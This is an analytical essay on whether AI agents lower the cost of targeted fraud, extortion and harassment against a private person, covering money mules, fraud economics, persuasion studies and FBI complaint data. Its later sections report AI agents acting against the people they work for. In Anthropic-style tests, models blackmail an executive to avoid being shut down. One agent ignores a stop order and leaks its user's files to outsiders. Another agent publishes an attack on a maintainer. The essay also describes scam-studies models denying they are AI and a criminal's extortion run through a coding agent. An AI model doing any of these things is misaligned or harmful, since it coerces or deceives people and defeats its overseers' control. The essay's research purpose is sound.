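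The response to the sceptic begins with whose agent it is. The man can lend his own agent his name and bank account. He may not want to use his name, because the police could trace him by it, but then he lacks a safe identity, a problem criminals had long before AI. An AI with its own aims has nobody, at first, to lend it a name.

Even that AI could take part in much of modern commerce, because strangers can now trade through companies that hold the payment and settle disputes. This is why Karnofsky can assume that a customer needn't appear in person. Such companies help the AI most with jobs that look innocent, since an intermediary who thinks he is delivering a parcel has no reason to ask whether his client could defend a reputation among criminals. They help much less with violence, because the person hired will usually know what the job is. Later sections cover the evidence on hiring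 and on whether payment and account checks stop agents.

Helpers may also act without pay, as the deputy head and the chair of governors did in the case of Combi's friend. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites more extreme cases as evidence that AI can persuade people to do dangerous things: suicides that news reports have linked to chatbots, and a companion bot that may have encouraged a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are poor evidence that an agent can recruit helpers on demand, because the people involved had come to the chatbots themselves and nobody had told the software to find a person for a particular job. An attacker who needs someone at the teacher's school has far fewer people to choose from, and needs one of them to do a specific thing.

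An AI can gain a reputation without having a body, though. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, released a bot called Truth Terminal on the social network X, where it posted crude jokes and musings to a few dozen followers. According to The Information, the investor Marc Andreessen began chatting with it and then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Somebody created a joke cryptocurrency in its honour, which the bot promoted without prompting from Ayrey, and the price soared. According to Know Your Meme, the bot's posts about how to use Andreessen's gift included a plan to "pay some humans to help me out".

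Truth Terminal's donors knew it was a bot, and that was much of its appeal, so its lack of a body did it no harm. But this is a single case of a rich admirer giving money to a well-known bot, and it doesn't show how often an agent that set out to raise money would succeed. The gift wasn't secret either, and Ayrey held the money on the bot's behalf, so the bot's access to it depended on a person with a legal identity.

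Karnofsky's human allies would be in the same position. Once one person agrees to rent the servers and hold the account, the AI's lack of a legal identity matters much less, because later helpers can deal with that person instead. The first recruit is the hardest to win over, because the AI does not yet have a record of keeping its word. That recruit could also keep the money or report the arrangement, and an AI without a lawful owner would have no legal recourse.

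## The middle view that obstacles move and defences can follow

Both sides assume in their calculations that the people protecting the teacher do nothing new. A capable agent raised the invented odds from 1 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,000 while banks, schools and the police carried on as before. People who hold the middle view drop that assumption. They accept that AI removes some bottlenecks, but they expect attackers to meet others, which defenders can strengthen. They think the teacher's danger depends on how quickly the defenders respond.

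The same multiplication works for defenders, since halving any of the five odds halves the overall odds of success. Cutting four of them to 36% of their value would bring the agent back from 60 successes in 1,000 to about one. None of the four defensive measures would have to be close to perfect, but they would have to cover whatever scheme the agent switched to, and somebody would have to put them in place.

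### Thompson's doubt and the case for resilience

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) highly praises Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. He grants that new technology normally leads to contests between offence and defence. Locks and lockpicks developed against each other, as did viruses and antivirus software, and the world survived. But he asks what happens if AI doesn't fit this pattern. Some researchers expect AI systems to start building better AI systems, and Thompson cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this happens by 2028. Cars changed the world, he notes, without being able to improve themselves. If he is right to worry, attackers' tools could improve again before defenders had finished responding to the last version.

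Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he accepts their forecast of slow effects on jobs but thinks AI's dangers are unusual, because even the developers don't expect some of them. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They complain that he leaves the restrictions vague.

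Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change employment slowly because organisations must buy products, rearrange work and satisfy regulators. They concede in their reply that an attacker can skip all of this. The man with a grudge can use a new agent on the day it comes out, so slow adoption doesn't protect the teacher from him. They therefore base their case about misuse on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

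Kapoor and Narayanan's most useful precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download them. They nevertheless became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect AI to cause a rough period, as the internet did in its early years, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

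They prefer resilience partly because they think restrictions would not fully keep AI from attackers. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only months. Evans (2026) nonetheless reported in late June that the American government was letting Anthropic supply its latest models only to about 100 named companies and agencies, and that OpenAI's new models faced the same limits. Such limits might delay the most sophisticated hacking, but they would probably do little to protect the teacher, since a man who wants her sacked can use an older model.

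Narayanan and Kapoor address Thompson's point about unexpected dangers in their guide in AI as Normal Technology, noting that cars and social media also had social effects that nobody could predict from the technology alone. The harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hasn't materialised. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is uniquely unpredictable. It is less reassuring about defence, because defenders can't strengthen an obstacle in advance without knowing that attackers are about to reach it, and they may learn this from the first victims.

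### Why a stolen password is worth so little

Bank fraud is a well-studied example of a bottleneck in an unexpected place. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), tried to explain why criminals offered stolen banking passwords for a small fraction of the money in the accounts. They argued that a thief with a password can move the money but can seldom keep it.

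Florêncio and Herley reason from the refunds that banks give. An American rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund the whole loss. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could send her savings to herself under another name, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't afford to offer refunds if this were easy, so it must be hard for customers and thieves alike. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks can reverse any transfer that a password alone can start. Irreversible methods, such as a Western Union transfer, required the sender to appear in person, show identification and sign.

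The thief gets round this with a money mule, who receives the stolen funds in their own account and sends them on. Many mules think they have found a real job working from home. The bank can reverse the transfer into the mule's account, but not the one the mule then makes. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps 10% as commission and forwards the rest.

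| | Before anyone notices | After the refund and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has, in effect, robbed the mule. If the mule can't pay, one of the banks takes the loss.

This makes willing mules more valuable than passwords. Researchers watching Torpig, a single network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer. Emptying every account that Torpig exposed would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) had already identified mule recruitment as the bottleneck, and the later paper adds banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. In either case, an AI that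 doubled the supply of stolen passwords would add little to the amount stolen, while one that recruited mules might add a lot.

The low price of passwords is only weak evidence for this account. Florêncio and Herley warn that the prices come from advertisements and that sellers often cheat, and say they knew of no published report of a completed sale. Their argument from refunds is stronger, because it relies only on banks offering refunds and staying solvent.

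It also has a narrow scope. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. Florêncio and Herley accept that Regulation E doesn't cover businesses, though banks often recovered much of the money stolen from them too, including $1.8 million of the $2 million taken from one firm.

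Florêncio and Herley also limit their claims to theft for money, which matters more for the teacher. Cash-out is a bottleneck for fraud and for extortion that demands payment, but not for a man who breaks into her email account to send obscene messages in her name. They close their paper by suggesting that hackers' turn towards profit was good news, because getting away with money is much harder than causing damage.

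### Payments that no bank can reverse

Banks cannot reverse cryptocurrency transfers, but this helps a password thief less than one might expect, because he must first buy the coins from someone. If the bank later reverses his payment, the seller has already handed over the coins and, like the mule, bears the loss. Anyone who sells cryptocurrency for bank transfers therefore has a strong reason to check who is paying.

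It helps a fraudster much more when the victim makes the payment herself. If he persuades the teacher to put $9,000 into a fake investment, she buys cryptocurrency under her own name and sends it to him. She has turned reversible money into irreversible money, which used to be the mule's job, so he doesn't have to pay anyone a commission. Regulation E gives her little protection, since it covers transfers that the customer didn't authorise and she authorised this one.

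Stealing this way depends on persuading the victim, and AI is more obviously useful for persuasion than for opening bank accounts. The FBI began counting AI-linked complaints in its 2025 report. According to Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams*, Americans filed more than 22,000 of them and reported losses of about $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. These totals leave out victims who didn't report and cases where nobody recognised that AI was used. They also don't show how many of the frauds would have worked without AI, or how many victims were chosen individually.

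The fraudster still has to turn his coins into something he can spend, and defenders have begun to target that step. In September 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, joined the tax authority and London's police in an operation against illegal traders who deal in cryptocurrency directly with other people. They visited three premises, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA, HMRC and the Met ramp up crackdown on illegal crypto trading* (2026). PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) reports that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, found that victims often reveal a scam earlier, while they are raising the money. A bank that notices this can step in before the irreversible transfer.

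Cryptocurrency hasn't made money mules obsolete. The FCA's *Firms crack down on money mules but need to do more* reports that firms closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, up from 184,935 in 2023, though the FCA cautions that the rise may partly reflect more customers and better detection. Criminals usually cashed out at the second to fifth account in a chain, most often through card payments that looked like ordinary shopping. LBC's *Rise in middle-aged money mules* adds that cryptocurrency cash-outs were fewer but larger.

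These figures complicate the idea that mules are scarce, since recruiters can evidently find them in large numbers. Britain alone closed almost as many suspected mule accounts in a year as Torpig would have required, and some had handled criminal money repeatedly before they were shut. Mules can still be the bottleneck if there is more stolen money than they can move, but an attacker who needs only one or two for a single victim may have little trouble finding them.

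There are also signs that fraud is shifting towards people as automated attacks become less common. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, found that fraud sessions at its mid-sized American banking customers fell by 11% and bot activity by 15% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Reported mule sessions rose by 25%, according to Biometric Update's *BioCatch reports rising mule activity in US, social engineering fraud in Spain*. The middle view predicts this kind of shift when one route gets harder. But the data come from one vendor's customers, and better detection of mules would also increase the number of reported sessions.

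Defenders don't always use what they know. British firms can warn each other about mules through the National Fraud Database. Yet they reported only 37% of the mules they removed between January 2022 and September 2023, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *FCA finds that firms are falling short*. The best firm reported 66% and the worst 6%. A mule whom one bank has removed can therefore look legitimate to another. The problem has apparently persisted, since Mondaq's *FCA Money Mules Review* (2026) lists declining reports to the database among the FCA's latest concerns.

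### Who defends a private person

A bank has fraud staff and a budget, and Regulation E gives it a reason to use them because it may have to cover a customer's loss. That rule protects the teacher's savings from a password thief far better than she could herself. Nobody has a similar duty to compensate her for damage to her reputation. If parents believe a false video and the school dismisses her, she may be able to sue, but that is slow and expensive, and a court can't make the parents forget the video.

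The under-defended systems that Kapoor and Narayanan name in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute belong to institutions, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Their remedies for cyberattacks also suit institutions. They want experts to test these systems for weaknesses with AI tools, and rewards for people who report flaws. This could secure a school's computers, but it wouldn't tell the head teacher whether the video in her inbox is genuine. The fuzzer precedent doesn't apply well to her either, because she has no special access to the parents' group chat and can't repair it before an attacker uses it.

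An institution can still protect a teacher with simpler measures. A school could refuse to act on an anonymous recording until somebody had checked where it came from and heard the teacher's account. This would make attacks on any member of staff less likely to succeed, whichever tool the attacker used. But the school has to adopt the rule, and a self-employed tutor has no employer to do so.

Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and technology, says in Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that many people's main defence is the thought that nobody would want to "mess with me specifically". He expects cheap AI to weaken that defence. He also thinks search engines may block fewer scam sites, now that criminals can make each one look new at almost no cost.

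McKenzie also gives an example of AI helping the victim. He used to write letters for bank customers who had rights under Regulation E but couldn't cite the rule or keep track of its deadlines. A chatbot can now write such letters for anyone. But he relays Dave Guarino's warning that an office staffed for 1,000 complaints a month may not cope with 100,000. AI might then speed up one customer's refund but lengthen the average wait.

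Delays in improving defences hurt individuals more than banks. A bank can absorb several years of extra fraud and pass the cost on to its customers while it improves its controls. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs many separate bodies to act and that American governments have been poor at organising such efforts. Even if those bodies eventually restore the balance between attackers and defenders, a teacher who lost her career in the meantime is unlikely to get it back.

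## Does AI remove the labour cost of attacking one person at a time?

A stranger who wants the teacher's savings has usually had little reason to attack her personally, because it would take hours and probably earn him nothing. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, addresses why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion people then online seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. Herley argued that most people aren't valuable enough to repay an attack that takes individual effort. An AI that supplied that effort for pennies would undermine his explanation.

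### When a victim is worth the effort

In Herley's model, an attacker's reward is N × Y × V. N is the number of people he attacks, Y is the yield (the share who fall for it) and V is the average amount he gets from each victim. Sending spam to twice as many people costs hardly any more. But if an attack takes an hour of work per person, twice as many people means twice the cost, and the attack makes money only when the expected gain from each target exceeds the per-target cost, c:

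Y × V > c

Suppose one target in 100 would hand over $500, so that each is worth $5 on average. If each target takes an hour of work at the American minimum wage of $7.25, the attacker loses an average of $2.25 per target. If a model did the same work for $1, he would make an average of $4 per target using the same trick on the same people.

Herley compares the two kinds of attack using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour at minimum wage on each target could reach 386 people for the same money. The spammer reached about 900,000 times as many. Personal attention improves the yield considerably, but by far less than that. Herley cites an experiment on phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links) in which generic emails fooled 16% of recipients,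 while emails that used information about the recipient fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many.

The personal attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people as she does, and each of her victims is worth 1,000 times as much as one of his, she still needs more than ten times his yield to earn more than he does. She also has to be able to tell which people are worth that much. According to Herley, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Even if the true share were ten times that, more than 80% of people would be below average, probably including a schoolteacher.

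Finding profitable targets also costs money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts this as part of the attacker's cost, along with turning access into money. In his example, an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, but only one person in 10,000 would be profitable. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. A mammogram flags people with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as people without it, and doctors have had decades and millions of cases in which to improve it. The attacker has no such records, and would have to find a great many profitable targets to learn which traits they share.

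Lower labour costs weaken this obstacle considerably. Herley's factor of 500 is the success rate the attacker needs (1 in 20) divided by the share of people who are profitable (1 in 10,000). If AI cut the whole cost of an attempt by 99%, he would need only one success in 2,000, and the trait would have to be only five times as common among profitable targets as in the whole population. A test as good as a mammogram would then be more than good enough. But this holds only if the whole cost falls, including the cost of collecting the money, and not just the cost of writing the messages.

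### What a model costs

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to language models. An exploit is a way of using a flaw to break into software. They value an attack as follows:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An attack on a piece of software costs about the same to develop whether the software has a thousand users or a million, so attackers prefer popular software. They also tend to treat all their victims alike, because studying each one would take too much human work. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, suits this approach because nearly everyone wants their files back.

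Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change both terms of the formula. Their model examined 200 little-used browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable, of which human reviewers confirmed 19. That hit rate would be poor for a finished product, but the model lowers the labour cost of examining software that nobody had thought worth the time. The other change is that a model can read what is on a victim's computer and work out what that person would pay most to protect.

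One estimate of the cost of searching people's emails for sensitive information used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the energy company. Older pattern-matching software searched them all for $1.50. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. At that price, a language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what it flagged was genuine. The older software found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was genuine. A harder search, for relationships that somebody might want to hide, found one employee's affair. Only a stronger model could do this reliably, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

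So the language models cost more than older software but less than paying people. The collection holds roughly 3,300 emails per employee, so someone who spent ten seconds on each would need more than nine hours to read one employee's mail. The table below adds the cost of paying that person minimum wage, with "several thousand dollars" set at $3,000 and an assumed payment of $500 from each victim who gives in.

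| Who reads the mail | Cost per employee | Paying victims needed per 1,000 targets to cover the reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person at $7.25 an hour | $67 | 134 |
| The stronger model | $20 | 40 |
| The cheapest suitable models | $0.40–$0.67 | about 1 |
| Older software | $0.01 | 0.02 |

A person reading at this rate would need more than one target in eight to pay, which is hardly plausible among strangers, while one in 1,000 is much more plausible. The stronger model's required rate falls between the two, and it did the kind of reading that matters most for blackmail. These prices are from early 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to drop. GPT-4o-mini, one of their cheap models, was more precise at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and it cost less than a hundredth as much. If the price of the harder search fell by the same factor, it would cost 20 cents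 per employee.

Some attacks, however, earn too little per target to cover even a very low price. The spam campaign earned about $0.000008 per email. If tailoring multiplied the response rate by 4.5, it would add less than $0.00003 per email, while the cheap models cost at least $0.00012 to read a single Enron email. A spammer would therefore lose money by having a model read even one email about each recipient. Frauds that take hundreds or thousands of dollars from each victim don't have this problem, so cheap models should make the most difference to them.

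The Enron figures also cover only the part of the attack after the attacker has the mail. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which a language model runs the attack once a computer is infected, including writing a ransom note that mentions the victim's own files. They argue that removing the human operators could make it worthwhile to attack lower-value victims. But the prototype leaves out the infection, as well as the negotiation and payment, and Herley had argued that getting the money is often the harder part. The prototype therefore removes labour from the middle of the attack but gives little evidence about the rest.

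### When there is only one target

Both cost models describe someone who attacks many people for money. Carlini and colleagues explicitly say that their attacker isn't interested in a small number of specific individuals. The man who wants the teacher sacked has only one target, which changes the calculation in two ways.

A man who targets only the teacher can't spread his fixed costs over many victims. Romance scammers, for example, often set up false profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. If one profile reaches 1,000 people, the identity costs at most ten cents per person. A man who buys it for the teacher alone pays the full price, which is more than a hundred times what it cost to have a cheap model read an Enron employee's mail. Labour may then be a small part of his costs, in which case making it free wouldn't save him much.

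On the other hand, an attacker with a personal grudge doesn't need to make a profit, and much of what he puts in has always been his own free time. If his grudge is strong, he would have spent that time even without AI. AI probably matters more for people with weaker grudges, who might spend five minutes giving instructions but would never have spent nine hours reading.

### Whether the cheap work is any good

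A lower cost helps an attacker only if the model does the job about as well as a person. In one of the earlier tests, in 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues compared four sets of phishing emails on 101 people. The click rate was 12% for generic emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% when a person helped the AI. The fully automated emails therefore got 4.5 times the click rate of generic ones, the same ratio that personal emails achieved in the experiment Herley cited, but without a person doing the personalising. An attacker still needs much more than a click to cause a loss, and with about 25 people per group the percentages are only rough.

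Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud that takes far more work. A scammer befriends or courts somebody by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked, and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders and money launderers. In a division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did nothing but find victims and win their trust, often with scripts to copy from. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

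This work follows Herley's condition closely. Because winning trust takes so long, the scammers ask early about a person's job, assets, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who looks poor or hard to manipulate. If conversation took less labour, they could keep people they now drop, but they would not necessarily start choosing victims in advance. They begin with mass messages and give personal attention to whoever answers, so the teacher is safe from them as long as she ignores the "wrong number" text.

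Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the job by having 22 people exchange messages with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was a language model imitating the way people text. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, against 18% for the human operator. If every participant received both requests, that is about ten people against four. With so few people, this is decent evidence that a model can keep up with a human at this task, but weak evidence that it is more than twice as good. The study also covered only the trust-building part of the scam, and did not test whether a model could persuade people to hand over their savings, which the syndicates give to senior staff.

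Commercial safeguards did not stop the romance-baiting conversations. Three widely used content filters flagged none of them, apparently because friendly chat looks harmless. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one. Models from all the major vendors also denied being AI when asked.

If models took over all the conversation, and every worker cost the syndicate the same, the Myanmar division's labour bill would fall by 87%. But senior staff would still have to finish each fraud, so the remaining labour cost would grow with the number of victims unless AI took over that work too.

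*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments, which tested AI persuasion. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

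Most of that advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. It answered with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at spotting false claims.

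This makes the result less useful to some attackers. A scammer who poses as a lonely businesswoman can't send 300 words of argument every second without giving himself away. He has to text at a human speed, and at that speed the AI had no advantage over the best-prepared humans. He may not need an advantage, though, because an AI that only matches a trained debater would still save him a lot of money if it could hold hundreds of conversations at once, with no workers to pay or guard. A flood of confident claims might also work well on a head teacher reading an anonymous complaint, at least until she checks with the teacher concerned.

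In another of the studies, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages, far more than it raised. A real appeal wouldn't cap gifts at £1, but the figures illustrate why paying people to persuade someone has been worthwhile only when that person has plenty to give. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to low-stakes persuasion tests applies here too.

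The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the policy studies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasion that fades can still do lasting harm if people act on it first. Someone may already have sent the money, or the school may have dismissed the teacher a few months before the parents stopped believing the story.

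### Fraud losses and AI's share of them

If AI has made it much cheaper to give each victim individual attention, frauds that need a lot of that attention should be growing, and they are. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints from the public about internet crime, puts total losses at $20.9 billion, up 26% on 2024. Among people aged 60 and over, losses to romance and similar confidence scams rose from $357 million in 2023 to $584 million in 2025, and losses to investment fraud rose from $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion.

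Most of this growth came from additional victims. Romance scam complaints in that age group rose by half, while the average loss per complaint went from about $53,000 to $57,000. Investment fraud complaints more than doubled, while the average loss went from about $193,000 to $208,000. Cheaper labour would produce this pattern by letting scammers work on more people at once, but so would more scam compounds or a greater willingness to report. The categories also don't show how much work went into each victim, since an investment scam can be anything from a months-long courtship to an advertisement featuring a fake celebrity.

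The FBI began counting complaints that mention AI in 2025, so it is too early to see a trend. The table compares these complaints with all complaints of the same kind.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share of complaints | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
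| Confidence and romance scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All complaints to the FBI | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to pay him.)

Harassment and stalking is the category closest to the man and the teacher, and AI turns up there somewhat more often than average. But these shares depend heavily on what victims can notice. A woman who finds a fake explicit picture of herself knows that somebody made it with AI, but a man who has texted a scammer for two months can't tell who, or what, wrote the messages. The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues said language models were already widespread in romance-baiting operations, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 2.7% unless most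 victims can't tell. The FBI itself thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved.

Larger estimates have the same problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America calculation that allows for unreported crime and puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, out of a total of $148.2 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still 4.3%. The calculation adjusts for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

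Even a better count of AI use wouldn't show how much of this fraud would have happened without AI. Staff numbers might be more informative than complaints. About 260 of the 300 people in the Myanmar division did work that a model could plausibly take over, so if AI were replacing them, the compounds would be getting money from more victims with fewer workers. The FBI's report shows no such change. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that still use trafficked people as forced labour.

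## Can an AI obtain compromising material on a chosen person?

A model can read one person's email for between 40 cents and $20, but someone has to obtain it first. The man who wants to ruin the schoolteacher has never met her and has no way into her accounts. He could look for something compromising in private data he steals or buys, or in her public writing, or he could have a program make it up. AI helps him more with some of these than with others, because only some of the work is reading.

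### Secrets in somebody's mailbox

In their Enron experiment, Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can find blackmail material without being told there is a secret to find. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. In one man's emails, it found a woman who appeared to be his wife, since they discussed groceries and errands, and a colleague with whom he flirted and met secretly. The model correctly concluded that he was having an affair. This required combining clues from many messages, which a keyword search can't do.

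The model found one affair among 150 employees, but nobody knows how many secrets the emails contained, so we can't tell how many it missed. The emails are also more than twenty years old, and Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into how often any particular behaviour appears in them.

The bigger limitation for the teacher's case is that the attacker already has the mail when the experiment starts. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken control of the victim's computer, perhaps because she ran an untrustworthy program. Their tests on images suggest how much this assumption matters. From 540 photos that one of the researchers took on a phone in 2024, models recovered the names, birth dates and addresses of family members, along with medical information from a scanned invoice. The researchers then had a model search a million images chosen at random from a public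 collection. It flagged 210 as sensitive financial material, but only 12 were. At about one cent per image, each correct find cost more than $800, and none involved a person chosen in advance.

A model also searched 680 recordings of Enron's business calls, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15, and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. Searching therefore costs little once an attacker has the right person's data, but these experiments provide no evidence that AI helps attackers get that data.

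### An agent that finds a secret in its inbox

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments tested whether models would both find a secret and use it. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes the set-up, in which an AI agent called Alex works at a simulated company and can use its email system. The emails reveal that a new executive is about to shut Alex down and is having an affair. Many models sent him a thinly veiled threat.

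Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Smaller models did it less often. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* ran the same scenario on seven of them and found rates of 28% for Gemma 3 12B, 18% for Ministral 8B and 3% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, while three others never did it. So a model doesn't have to be among the most capable to identify an affair as material for blackmail. A score of zero is harder to interpret, since the model may have failed to identify the opportunity or may have identified it and not acted on it.

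Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the test was artificial. Nolan quotes them as saying that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they expected real deployments to offer better alternatives. They had also written the affair into the emails and given the agent access to the inbox. The high rates therefore show that models of that generation could recognise leverage and were willing to use it, but the test did not measure whether they could have obtained the compromising material themselves.

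Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than later models such as Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't train those later models on the lookalike scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of a general change. In experiments, Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

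*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small replication with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, none of which blackmailed anyone in 24 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. In half of the runs, the answer was cut off before the model stated its decision, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* suggests that companies now train their models to refuse this scenario because it has been public for so long, and concludes that a real test would need harder and less familiar scenarios.

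Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company and misleading its investors. In some runs it helps him. In one, it finds records of a $35,000 "consulting fee" paid to his personal account, passes information from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and then warns investors, although he has told it to stop taking actions. It found damaging information in his private files and sent it to people he did not want to have it, though it made no threats or demands and many people would approve of the warning. Lynch and colleagues were deliberately searching for failures and caution that their frequencies are rough. They also mention a real case in which an agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

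All these tests measure what an agent does without instructions to blackmail anyone. They are most relevant to an agent that goes wrong, or to an AI with its own aims. The man with a grudge can make the threat himself, so whether a model would send it matters much less to him.

### A criminal who got both the data and the reading from AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to extort organisations in the summer of 2025. He may have targeted 17 or more in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent helped him break into their networks and copy personal, medical and financial records. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes threatening to publish the data. The ransoms ranged from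 $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were typically due within two or three days. Anthropic banned his accounts.

This case supports the view that an agent can obtain the means of an attack as an ordinary task. It also shows how a theft from an organisation can produce leverage over private people. The agent drew up "profit plans", which listed extorting individuals as one option. In Anthropic's reconstruction of such a plan, the criminal could threaten to disclose the gifts of an organisation's major donors. The account of the case does not mention that he threatened any individual or that anyone paid.

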